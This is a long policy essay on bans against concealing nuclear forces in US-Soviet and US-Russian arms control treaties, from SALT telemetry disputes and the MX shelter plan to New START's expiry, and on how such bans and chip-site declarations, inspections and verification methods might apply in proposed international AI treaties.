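Heritage, one of the critics, cited an article by the former defense secretary Melvin Laird on the SS-20, a mobile missile whose range was too short for the SALT limits to cover. According to the article, American analysts had decoded the SS-20's telemetry and learned that it flew with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel instead, it could have reached intercontinental range. Graybeal thought the article "stretched the facts considerably". But if the story was true, the encryption had failed to hide the important fact, so it was hardly a breach. Publishing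 the story also revealed to Soviet engineers which code to change.

SALT II did not list which telemetry each side had to leave unencrypted. Graybeal defended this vagueness because a list would have shown Moscow which data the Americans needed, and because general wording let Washington object to new practices. But he also expected telemetry to become one of the most "sensitive and dangerous" subjects the commission would face, because a detailed complaint could reveal the same information as a list.

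By January 1984 the White House was calling Soviet encryption of missile telemetry a violation. It cited the "nature and extent" of encryption on new missiles, but its public findings did not identify which readings were missing. McClure put the share of encrypted telemetry at 95 to 100 percent on six types of missile, a figure not included in the official findings.

The dispute over the SS-X-25 missile shows how encrypting telemetry could make compliance harder to verify. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM, and the Soviet Union had already named a different missile. It maintained that the SS-X-25 was only a version of an older one. To count as an existing type, a missile had to stay within 5 percent of the old one's length, diameter, launch weight and throw-weight. Analysts rely on telemetry to estimate throw-weight that precisely. Another rule required the single warhead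 on such a missile to make up at least half its throw-weight. The White House believed that the SS-X-25 broke this rule as well, but it had data from only one test.

The vague wording let Washington complain, as Graybeal had hoped, but it also meant that the Soviets could not end the dispute by restoring an agreed set of readings. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a directive to American agencies, recorded that the practice had continued despite requests to correct it. START settled the dispute in 1991 with a near-total ban.

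### The findings of 1984 and 1985

President Reagan sent Congress his first report on Soviet compliance on 23 January 1984. It covered seven issues, from chemical weapons to the size of nuclear tests. A second report, in February 1985, covered more issues. The reports graded their findings by confidence, and the table shows the grades for four issues under SALT II and the ABM Treaty.

| Issue | January 1984 | February 1985 |
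|---|---|---|
| Encryption of telemetry | Violation | Violation |
| SS-16 deployment at Plesetsk | Probable violation | Probable violation |
| SS-X-25 as a second new type | Probable violation | Violation |
| Radar at Krasnoyarsk | Almost certain violation | Violation |

SALT II had never entered into force, which weakened the first three charges. The White House argued that both governments had a legal duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed, and that this duty lasted until 1981, when the United States made clear it would not ratify. After that, each side had only a political commitment to respect the terms as long as the other did.

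The reports cleared the Soviet Union on some points. The White House (1985) did so on two questions under the Interim Agreement, the reuse of old missile sites and the conversion of old missile submarines.

A third report, in December 1985, added the charge that the Soviet Union had concealed the association between ICBMs and their launchers during tests, which SALT II specifically forbade (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*). The Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the report's charges as an "anti-Soviet song and dance" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*). One American official told reporters that the report was a "political document" and did not give a balanced picture (The Press, *Arms experts fault report*, 1985).

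The best-confirmed charge concerned Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviet Union was building a large radar deep in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty. But the radar was an enormous building in plain view, and the dispute was about its purpose, not concealment. The charges that did involve concealment relied more on classified evidence, and the encryption charge also relied on Washington's own judgment of how much information its sensors had lost.

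### Whether the commission worked

Buchheim summed up the official view of the 1970s in a written answer to a senator. He wrote that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviets had stopped the practice or new information had removed the concern. Graybeal knew of only one clear violation, in which the Soviets broke the commission's own procedures by falling behind in dismantling 41 old launchers. They admitted the delay before the Americans could raise it, and agreed to send no more submarines with replacement launchers on sea trials until they had caught up.

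The critics saw the same cases as a series of small Soviet gains. In their view, Moscow pushed each provision to its legal limit, stopped when it had what it wanted, and suffered no penalty. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) argued that the threat of American withdrawal behind every complaint was not believable, because a President who had worked for years to get a treaty would not abandon it over something he could describe as a minor violation.

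Senator John Glenn made a similar point at the 1979 hearing. He said nobody would want to accuse the Soviets of breaking SALT II after the effort the administration was putting into selling it. Graybeal disagreed. He said that an unanswered question would "fester" and destroy support for the treaty, so its supporters had the most reason to raise problems early.

The record of the 1970s supports Graybeal on this narrower point, since the Ford and Carter administrations did raise awkward cases while negotiating SALT II. But the concessions they won were easy to make, because removing a net or a shelter required little sacrifice and both governments wanted the next treaty. Encryption protected information about a new generation of missiles, so Moscow would have lost far more by giving it up.

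The politics had changed as well. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, found that the Reagan administration heavily played down the commission in its first term, and that public accusations of cheating made useful talks in the commission harder. By 1984 SALT II had no prospect of ratification, relations were poor, and the charges were public. Any of these could explain why Moscow did not yield, so we cannot conclude from the 1980s that private complaints would have worked better.

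Neither side proved the other's intent in any dispute over covers. Most covers had a plausible ordinary use, and the documents that could have shown another purpose were in the other government's files. Satellite evidence could also be misleading. In October and November 1975, an American early-warning satellite detected bright flashes over the Soviet Union, and officials feared that lasers were blinding it. They concluded that the flashes came from fires along broken gas pipelines, although Heritage reported that some military analysts considered them too strong for that. The Americans also took about four years to satisfy themselves that new silos at Soviet missile fields were command posts.

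The governments made progress when they stopped arguing about motive. The United States gave up its shelters without admitting they were concealment, and the Soviet Union removed its net while denying the agreement applied.

### What nobody found

Everard quotes the American reconnaissance expert Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". This history includes only detected cases, so it cannot show what share of Soviet concealment the Americans caught. Buchheim could have given the senators the same answer even if the Americans had missed half of it.

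The public record is even narrower because the United States did not raise everything it saw. Buchheim said the country should avoid trivial complaints and any that would endanger intelligence sources. Graybeal knew of no case in which protecting sources had kept the United States from making its argument. The February 1985 report, however, left out some issues still under review.

A 1975 episode gives a rare check on American estimates. The CIA expected Moscow to report six submarine launchers above 740, the level beyond which it had to scrap old ones. Moscow reported 23, and the CIA then confirmed the higher number. The Soviets had not cheated, since they had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers. The CIA had warned that another submarine might have gone to sea, but its estimate was still much too low, even though the launchers were large and nobody was trying to hide them. The Americans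 learned of the error from the Soviet report.

Even given Katz's remark, some allegations are more likely than others. Graybeal argued that even undetected cheating has drawbacks, because a secret programme takes longer and a missile that engineers cannot test properly is less reliable. His argument makes a large hidden force of new missiles less plausible, but it is weaker against hidden stocks of old missiles, which the Soviet Union had tested openly for years. McClure claimed that it had kept between 1,300 and "several thousand" of these. The Interim Agreement limited launchers, and the satellites that checked those limits could not count spare missiles in warehouses.

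## Hiding that the treaties allowed

The bans on concealment protected each side's ability to count the other's weapons. They gave neither side a right to know where each weapon was at a given moment, and both governments spent heavily to keep that secret. A state that knows only how many missiles its enemy has cannot target them, but if it also knows where they are, it may be able to destroy most of them before the enemy fires. The same distinction between number and location would arise in an AI agreement if a state were willing to report how many chips it owned but not where it kept them all.

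The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, explained in *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* why hiding missiles' locations could make a crisis less dangerous. If an enemy cannot destroy a country's missiles, the country's leaders can wait, and the enemy gains little by striking first. The chapter is from OTA's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), which compares eleven ways to protect a new American missile. For one of them, the report describes in unusual detail how engineers planned to reveal the number of missiles while hiding their locations.

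### 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters

By the late 1970s the US Air Force feared that Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to destroy its silos. In September 1979 President Carter approved a plan for the MX, a new ICBM with ten warheads. The Air Force would build 4,600 concrete shelters in the desert valleys of Nevada and Utah, about a mile apart, and distribute 200 missiles among them. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters. It would occupy one, and the other 22 would hold decoys. A huge truck would move the missile and the decoys around the cluster so that nobody outside could tell which shelter held the real one.

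OTA assumed that each attacking warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying the shelter it was aimed at. If the attacker has no more warheads than there are shelters, the number of surviving missiles is then about

(shelters − 0.85 × attacking warheads) ÷ 23.

An attack with 2,700 warheads would destroy about 2,300 of the 4,600 shelters and leave about 100 missiles. Knowing the total number of missiles would not help a Soviet planner, but if the Soviet Union learned which shelters held them, 200 warheads would be enough to destroy about 170 missiles.

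The formula also shows that the plan depended on arms control. OTA thought the Soviet Union could have as many as 7,000 warheads available for such an attack by 1990. For 100 missiles to survive, the United States would then need about 8,250 shelters, which raised the estimated cost from $43.5 billion to $62.4 billion in 1980 dollars. A treaty limit on Soviet warheads would have made the smaller system safe, but OTA warned that Soviet negotiators could demand large concessions in return.

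### Letting satellites confirm the total

The Soviets had to be able to confirm by satellite that there were 200 missiles without learning which shelters held them. The designers' main solution was to let the Soviets count each missile before it was hidden. Workers would assemble the missile and its launching equipment slowly and in the open, outside the shelter fields. A special vehicle would then carry it along a single connecting road to its cluster of shelters. Large earth barriers would close off the cluster, so crews could not bring in a second missile without removing a barrier, and satellites would detect the removal.

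The designers also planned a way to check a cluster for extra missiles. Each shelter had two removable plugs in its roof, and the whole procedure took seven days:

1. On the first day, the truck took the missile to the cluster's maintenance building and left a decoy in every shelter.
2. On the second, crews cleared five feet of earth from the roofs and lifted out the plugs.
3. For the next two days, the roofs stayed open for the satellites.
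4. Crews then spent two days putting back the plugs and the earth.
5. On the last day, the truck returned the missile to one of the shelters.

The decoys had notches that lined up with the holes in the shelter roof, so a satellite could see through and confirm that the shelter held no missile. If all 23 shelters passed this check, the only missile in the cluster had to be the one in the maintenance building. On the last day the truck would stop at every shelter and appear to unload at each, making the missile's location secret again.

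The Soviets could work out where the missile was while the roofs were open, so opening many clusters at once would have exposed much of the force. GAO, Congress's auditor, doubted that the roof plugs were worth having. It judged that the plan's primary method of verification should keep extra missiles from going undetected, and that the view ports in particular appeared unnecessary.

### Making a decoy good enough

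Hiding which shelters held missiles was harder. The missile and its launcher weighed 500,000 pounds (about 230 tonnes), enough to tilt the ground slightly as the truck passed. The equipment gave off heat and chemical vapours, the warheads emitted neutrons and gamma rays, and the metal disturbed the local magnetic field. OTA listed ten kinds of physical evidence that might reveal a missile, and a decoy had to imitate each one unless engineers could shield or remove it. Crews also had to behave the same way at every shelter, with the same equipment and for the same length of time.

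Distance helped with some of these problems. A magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so it is more than a million times stronger at 100 feet than at two miles. But the Air Force planned to fence only 2.5 acres around each shelter and let ranchers, miners and campers use the land in between. A Soviet agent could have buried a sensor beside a road. If the sensor could distinguish a truck carrying a missile from one carrying a decoy, just one in the middle of a cluster would show which half held the missile.

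OTA knew of no physical law that made the concealment impossible, but thought nobody could be confident of hiding the missiles until the system had been tested at full scale. One overlooked signal that satellites could detect might reveal the locations of all 200 missiles, and the United States might never find out. If the Air Force suspected a leak, reshuffling the whole force would take 9 to 12 hours, while a Soviet missile could arrive in about half an hour.

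The tests never settled the matter, because President Reagan rejected the shelter plan in October 1981. The plan is therefore good evidence that capable engineers thought they could reveal the number of missiles without revealing their locations, but weak evidence that they would have succeeded.

### What counted as a launcher

The plan involved deliberate hiding on a vast scale, but the United States interpreted SALT II's ban on concealment as allowing it. The treaty limited the number of launchers, and the United States was offering to let the Soviet Union check that number.

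The Soviet government objected on different grounds. SALT II prohibited new fixed ICBM launchers, and the Soviets argued that each of the 4,600 planned shelters was one. The United States replied that a shelter could not launch a missile by itself, because the power supply, communications and lifting gear all travelled with the missile.

The American reply was sound as a reading of the treaty's definition, but the Soviet objection had a practical basis. A shelter field contains almost everything a much larger force would need except the missiles. In its chapter on arms control, OTA imagined the Soviet Union building a similar system and keeping spare missiles in storage. The Soviets could then attempt a breakout by filling the empty shelters faster than the United States could respond. They could also add missiles secretly, and *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* warned that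 these might be especially hard to find once in place. GAO was more optimistic, but it was judging an American system whose missiles would be assembled openly. The danger OTA described would be greatest if a state had stockpiled missiles before counting began.

### Submarines and surface ships

Missile submarines had for years allowed a rival to count launchers without knowing where they were, and this required no decoys or roof plugs. A submarine takes years to build and has to leave the yard by water, where satellites can see it. Its missile tubes are part of the hull, so an observer who has identified the class of submarine knows how many launchers it carries. The submarine can then hide at sea without affecting the count. OTA concluded that the United States could put MX missiles on small submarines and that the Soviet Union could verify their number with techniques already in use.

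A counting rule in the 1991 treaty START I made this simpler still. Each launcher in service counted as holding a missile, and according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, neither side could exclude a launcher because it was empty. Observers therefore had to find the launchers but did not have to look inside them. The rule worked for submarines because navies have little reason to build launch tubes they do not intend to fill. The MX plan depended on having 22 empty shelters for every full one, so it would have been useless if each shelter had counted as a missile.

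START I also forbade underground facilities that missile submarines could enter. A submarine that moved in and out of a tunnel would have been much harder to count.

By contrast, OTA found that negotiators had been unable to devise a way to count missile-carrying surface ships without making them too easy to attack. Special features that identified the ships from above would also have helped the Soviet navy follow them, and confining the ships to certain waters would have narrowed its search. SALT II banned such ships. A weapon can be counted safely only if it can be seen for a time and then reliably hide, which a surface ship cannot do.

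### Rules for missiles on trucks

The later treaties had to deal with Soviet missiles on trucks, which crews could hide in forests. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Article XII prohibited "concealment measures which impede verification" and dropped the word "deliberate", which the treaties of 1972 and 1979 had included. A government that complained of concealment no longer had to prove the other side's intent.

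Without an exception, this stricter rule would have banned ordinary camouflage. Article XII therefore exempts "cover or concealment practices" within a deployment area if they are part of normal training, maintenance and operations. It also permits shelters that protect missiles from the weather. This exemption replaced the old one for current construction practices. Whether concealment was allowed now depended mainly on where it took place and what activity it was part of.

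The *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991), which covered long-range weapons, took the same approach. Article IX bans concealment that impedes verification, including at test ranges, where nothing may hide the link between a missile and its launcher. It exempts concealment at ICBM bases and deployment areas. A Soviet crew could lawfully hide a missile truck under a net at its base, but not a new launcher at a test range. The exemption let crews hide from attack at their bases without hiding the tests that showed the other side what a weapon could do.

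If nets were legal at the bases, the other side needed another way to count the trucks. START I confined them to areas of known size:

- **Restricted areas.** Each covered at most five square kilometres and held no more than ten launchers. The garages could not have room for more launchers than the state had declared there.
- **Deployment areas.** Each restricted area lay inside a larger zone of up to 125,000 square kilometres, a little smaller than Greece. The launchers could move about in this zone on routine outings.
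- **Dispersal.** In a crisis, a government could order an "operational dispersal" and send the launchers outside the zone as well.

A deployment area could be 25,000 times as large as a restricted area. The other side could count the launchers in the restricted area in peacetime, and the launcher crews could use the deployment area to survive an attack.

### Opening the garages on request

Both treaties also required cooperative measures, which SALT II had only permitted. Under the INF Treaty, either side could name a base for truck-mounted long-range missiles and ask to see it. The other side then had to open the garage roofs and bring out all the missiles on their launchers. The missiles at these bases were legal, but the United States wanted to be sure that no banned SS-20s were among them. Article XII of START I kept these displays and extended them to heavy bombers and missiles on trains.

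| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed to begin the display | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| End of the display, measured from the request | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| Requests allowed each year | 6 | 7 |
| Limit on repeated requests | One base at a time | Any one base at most twice a year |

These displays allowed missiles on trucks to be counted, as the roof plugs were meant to allow for the MX, but in hours instead of days. Afterward, the crews could close the roofs or drive away, so the missiles' recorded locations soon went out of date, but the count remained useful.

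The INF Treaty handled missiles in transit in a similar way. A state did not have to report a move until 48 hours after completing it. The report gave the times and places of departure and arrival, and a position for at least every fourth day of the journey. The other side could compare this with its satellite photographs to check that every missile was accounted for, but it received the report too late to attack the convoy.

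Neither treaty let a state hide its bases. START I required each side to report the number and location of its delivery vehicles, and any changes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The two governments also exchanged coordinates and site diagrams, which they agreed not to publish. A state could keep secret only which of its launchers were at base and where the others had gone.

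### Serial numbers, inspectors and test data

START I required every missile built for a mobile launcher to have a unique identifier. Without identifiers, inspectors who saw identical missiles at two bases could not tell whether they were two missiles or one that had been moved. An inspector who found an unlisted missile, or the same identifier twice, had evidence of cheating without seeing the entire force at once. Inspectors could not use this method to find a missile that was kept away from every site they visited.

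Inspectors could reduce that risk by watching the factory. The INF Treaty let each side keep permanent monitors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah. The MX designers had planned for satellites to count missiles as workers assembled them, and the monitors at Votkinsk could make a similar count from the ground. Each side could also inspect bases up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five, and 10 times a year for the last five, or 185 times in all.

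START I added several kinds of short-notice inspection. In one, inspectors chose a missile at a base and counted its warheads, which satellites had never been able to do. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, provided the inspectors could still count them.

The treaties still allowed the least secrecy in flight tests. Article X of START I required the testing side to broadcast all the telemetry from its measurements, and the two sides also exchanged recordings. But the testing side decided what to measure, so it could keep information from its rival by not collecting it, though its own engineers would then have to do without it too.

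This combination seems to have worked well. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no known major failure in the systems used to verify the INF Treaty, START I and its successor, New START. These systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, such as the development of a banned missile, and detected all of them. Like the record of the 1970s, this one leaves out any cheating that nobody detected. The ban on concealment was also only one part of these systems, which included satellites, declarations, inspections and displays.

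### The end of New START

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Article X repeated, with little change, the ban on concealment, the rule for test ranges, and the exemptions for ICBM bases and weather shelters. The treaty gave all ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers unique identifiers and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Its telemetry rules were looser, since the two governments exchanged data on at most five agreed launches a year.

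The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. His government promised to stay within the numerical limits but did not mention the ban on concealment, and it stopped providing the data that had let the United States check the limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. The two governments therefore disagreed about whether the ban still applied to Russia.

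New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two sides worked on a replacement. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump declined the offer and let the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor. His administration wanted a new agreement that included China. In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals while there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

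All the main Soviet-American and Russian-American agreements that banned concealment have now ended, apart from one that never began.

| Agreement | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Expired, though both sides said they would keep observing it |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| SALT II | Never | The two governments did not ratify it |
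| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Expired |

The INF Treaty had critics before it ended, and *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (Chekov, 2024) lists the fact that it bound only two countries among its controversial features. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which had more parties, also banned concealment, but Russia left it in November 2023 and the United States suspended its participation a month later. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which caps the size of underground nuclear tests, forbids interference with national technical means but has no clause on concealment.

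In late 2026, no arms control treaty appears to bar Russia and the United States from hiding their nuclear forces from each other's satellites, so either could build a roof over a silo field without breaking an agreement with the other. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov as expecting "very lengthy, meticulous" negotiations on a replacement treaty. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association reported that negotiations on new limits had not begun by December.

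## Proposals for declared and inspectable AI compute sites

The SALT negotiators wrote their ban on concealment for missiles, and researchers have copied it into a draft treaty on AI. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental work, to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. MIRI published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law" and call their figures guesses. In November 2025, a MIRI team published a revised version with a fuller commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,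 2025), which kept most of the articles but gave the United States and China much more control.

### The 1972 ban in a treaty on AI

Article X of both versions repeats the 1972 promise "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", changing only the name of the agreement in the rest of the sentence. It also repeats the duties to use national technical means lawfully and not to interfere with them.

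The draft omits the 1972 exemption for current practices, which had protected the roofs of factories and shipyards. Ordinary data centre roofs would still be allowed, because the ban covers only deliberate concealment and these roofs are there to keep out the weather. But a state that had long kept its servers in a disguised building could no longer defend the disguise as a current practice. The two sides would also not need to argue about which practices were current when they signed.

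The ban on concealment would cover far more in MIRI's proposed treaty than it did in the 1972 Interim Agreement, because it protects the verification of a treaty's other terms. The Interim Agreement limited little more than missile launchers and submarines. MIRI's treaty would limit training runs, chips, chip factories and some kinds of research, so hiding any of these from the other side's sensors could be a breach.

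The draft treaty also defines national technical means, which the SALT negotiators avoided doing. The definition covers satellites, aircraft, signals collection and "cyber" capabilities. If American intelligence officers broke into a Chinese data centre's network to see what its chips were doing, and Chinese engineers discovered them and shut them out, the engineers' work might count as interference under a literal reading of the treaty. China could answer that the break-in was unlawful and therefore unprotected, much as Moscow could have argued about the American listening posts.

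In their notes on precedent, Scher and colleagues quote the ABM Treaty's provisions on national technical means and non-interference, but not its provision on concealment, and mention that the INF Treaty has similar language. The INF Treaty, signed in 1987, dropped the word "deliberate" from its ban on concealment, but MIRI's draft keeps it. Under that wording, a government that complained about a disguised building would have to show intent, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union managed to do in their disputes over covers in the 1970s. Scher and colleagues also caution that a precedent shows states can agree to a measure but does not guarantee that the measure will work for AI.

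### Moving the chips to declared sites

The treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. A million H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their rated speed would pass that limit in about 42 minutes. Nobody outside a building can count the operations inside it, so the treaty controls the chips.

Article V covers every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. That many chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a banned training run would be impractical on a smaller cluster. The threshold is very low by industry standards. A single rack of 72 Blackwell chips exceeds it, and the New Carlisle site in Indiana has more than 50,000 times the threshold capacity. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if a fast enough connection joins them or if they work on the same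 job.

Each state would have to do the following:

1. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, it finds every such cluster on its territory and brings it into a declared site.
2. By the same deadline, it submits a register of the clusters. The register gives their locations, the types and numbers of chips, serial numbers where available, and how the chips are connected. The state updates it at least every 90 days.
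3. It gives at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors may watch the move. Under the revised version they must also approve it.
4. It counts broken chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.

The serial numbers would serve the same purpose as the unique identifiers on START I's mobile missiles.

Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new chips from fabrication to installation, and any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. Scher and colleagues compare this with the INF Treaty, which placed monitors at the gates of missile plants. They consider it feasible because the industry is so concentrated. In 2025 the Taiwanese company TSMC made almost all of the most advanced AI processors, probably at two or three plants. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it already accepts nuclear inspections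 without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

A state also may not spread its chips over so many sites that monitoring them all becomes infeasible, and it must merge sites if the treaty's inspection body asks. Inspectors must be able to reach every site, for example within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights.

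Article V also contains its own ban on concealment. States may not split up, conceal or reassign chips to avoid declaring them, and may not rotate small stocks between sites to defeat monitoring. This rule does not mention national technical means, so it would also cover hiding chips from an inspector in a place satellites cannot see, such as a locked storeroom.

### How long the search would take

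Scher and colleagues would let most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are, under their current owners, once inspectors had fitted monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them over a network, as cloud computing customers already do.

Governments would find the smaller clusters mainly through paperwork. Owners would have to report them, and officials would compare the reports with sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server manufacturers. Foreign inspectors could check samples of these records. Governments could also buy chips from their owners, offer cheap electricity at declared sites, or pose as black-market dealers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

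The proposal would start with the largest clusters. The table compares the proposed target dates with the time a cluster would need for a run of 10²⁴ operations, assuming it runs at half its rated speed in a faster, less precise number format.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
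| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The targets closely follow the training times, so for most cluster sizes, inspectors would arrive about when a banned run could finish. The order also secures most of the computing capacity early, because a few sites hold most of the chips. But the last row conflicts with the treaty's deadline of 120 days for every cluster. A state that searched honestly could be in breach for more than a year because a university department failed to report two racks.

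The more serious problem is that the plan relies on each government to find the chips on its own territory, and a government could undermine its own search to protect a secret project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to address it.

### Revealing where everything is

MIRI's proposed register would reveal the locations of sites as well as their number, whereas the MX plan would have revealed only the number of missiles. A data centre also cannot leave its declared site to hide, as mobile launchers under START I could leave their bases.

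Scher and colleagues intend consolidation to leave AI chips exposed to attack. They write that consolidated chips are easier to watch and "disable if necessary", and that the prospect of losing them should deter a state from attempting a breakout. Article XII of their draft allows states to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware as a last resort against a party that is trying to build superintelligence. Consolidation mainly helps other states know which sites to target. It does little to lengthen the time a breakout would take, since a large site could pass the training limit within hours of its owner expelling the inspectors.

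A government might accept the arrangement if it trusted its rivals to use this power only as the treaty permits. Without that trust, it might object much as Khrushchev did to inspections.

### Who can order an inspection

Monitoring at declared sites would be continuous. The methods would include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Some of the declared work would also be repeated to see whether it gives the same results. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were doing something prohibited, the owner would have to switch them off.

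The treaty allows challenge inspections of other places. Once the treaty's executive council approves one, the state must give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The requesting state and the inspected state must both accept the inspectors, so the treaty's staff would keep lists of people approved in advance. No state has to admit more than 20 such inspections a year.

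The two versions differ most on who approves an inspection. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires a majority vote of a 15-state council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, so a suspected state cannot block an inspection with its vote alone. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China and acts by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, even though hidden sites in these two countries would matter most.

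Scher and colleagues chose this structure because they doubt that either the United States or China would join a treaty it did not control. They also expect both countries to rely mainly on their own intelligence services, and the treaty's staff would have to tell both governments everything they learn. A veto would look suspicious, and the other side could respond with sanctions or worse. But it would still have to judge the site from outside, as the Americans judged Soviet silos in 1972.

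### Checking what chips do without seeing secrets

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, a state would have to report any training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and give inspectors access to the code and data before the run begins. The revised version would let inspectors examine this material on site but not remove drives or files. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. AI companies guard their code and trained models as their most valuable property, so many would see even supervised access as a threat.

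Two reports from July 2025 describe ways to limit what inspectors learn. One of them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes that companies declare who owns each large collection of chips and what the chips have run. The rule would apply to collections of thousands of high-end chips, which would exempt almost everyone except major AI developers and cloud companies. Another government or a neutral organisation could carry out the inspections.

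The declarations would contain trained models and code, which the other side would not read. One way to do this is to run tests on a small "trusted cluster" of computers that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies the machines and makes sure nobody tampers with them. The inspected side controls the room, searches people as they leave, and limits how much data can go out, perhaps blocking radio signals with a metal enclosure. The machines then run agreed tests on the declared material, such as repeating random parts of a training run. If only a pass or fail result leaves the room, it is hard to smuggle out a model.

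Baker and colleagues suggest detecting diverted chips by tracing random samples from manufacture to destruction. The samples can be fairly small. If a state had secretly moved 1 percent of its registered chips, a random check of 300 would have a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, of finding at least one missing. Sampling cannot find chips that were never registered.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues made harsher assumptions: that developers could soon train large models across many small data centres, that better methods would quickly reduce the number of chips needed, and that treaties would have to cover secret military uses. They found that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would put purpose-built monitoring devices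 in data centres and send the results to another data centre that both sides had checked, which could test the results without exposing private information.

| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states must show | Where every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is, and what it does | Who owns thousands of chips or more, and what they run | That computing in large and small data centres follows agreed rules |
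| Who checks | US and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | Another state or a third party | Other parties to the agreement, using jointly checked equipment |
| What they learn | Locations, code, data and results of monitoring | Ownership, and ideally only a pass or fail for each test | Whether the rules were followed, ideally without the private data |
| Main protection for secrets | Supervised access on site | Secure hardware and trusted clusters | Monitoring devices and a jointly checked data centre |

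Scher and colleagues cite both reports to support their basic plan to find existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. They also cite an earlier catalogue of verification methods by MIRI researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart.

The more private designs are also less ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers have solved a long list of problems. They note that individuals on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would be available much sooner, but it is hard to know how well they would work.

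### What a concealment ban would add

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that declared sites do no undeclared work, and that no undeclared sites exist. A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 30 percent of hidden sites, the state will build a hidden site and face a 30 percent chance of being caught.

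A ban on concealment mainly helps with the search for undeclared sites. It is nearly redundant at a declared site, because a cover over the building would hide little from inspectors who are inside with a list of serial numbers. Satellites would also add little there. Harack and colleagues conclude that intelligence collected from outside is of limited use for checking computation, though it can show how much computing or power infrastructure a rival is building.

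Article V already makes hidden clusters illegal, but the ban lets a government complain earlier. Suppose satellites show that a state has disguised the cooling equipment on a large warehouse. Under the ban, the observing government can object to the disguise itself as a possible breach, without having to argue that chips are probably inside. The other state then has to explain the disguise or remove it, as both governments did with silo covers in the 1970s.

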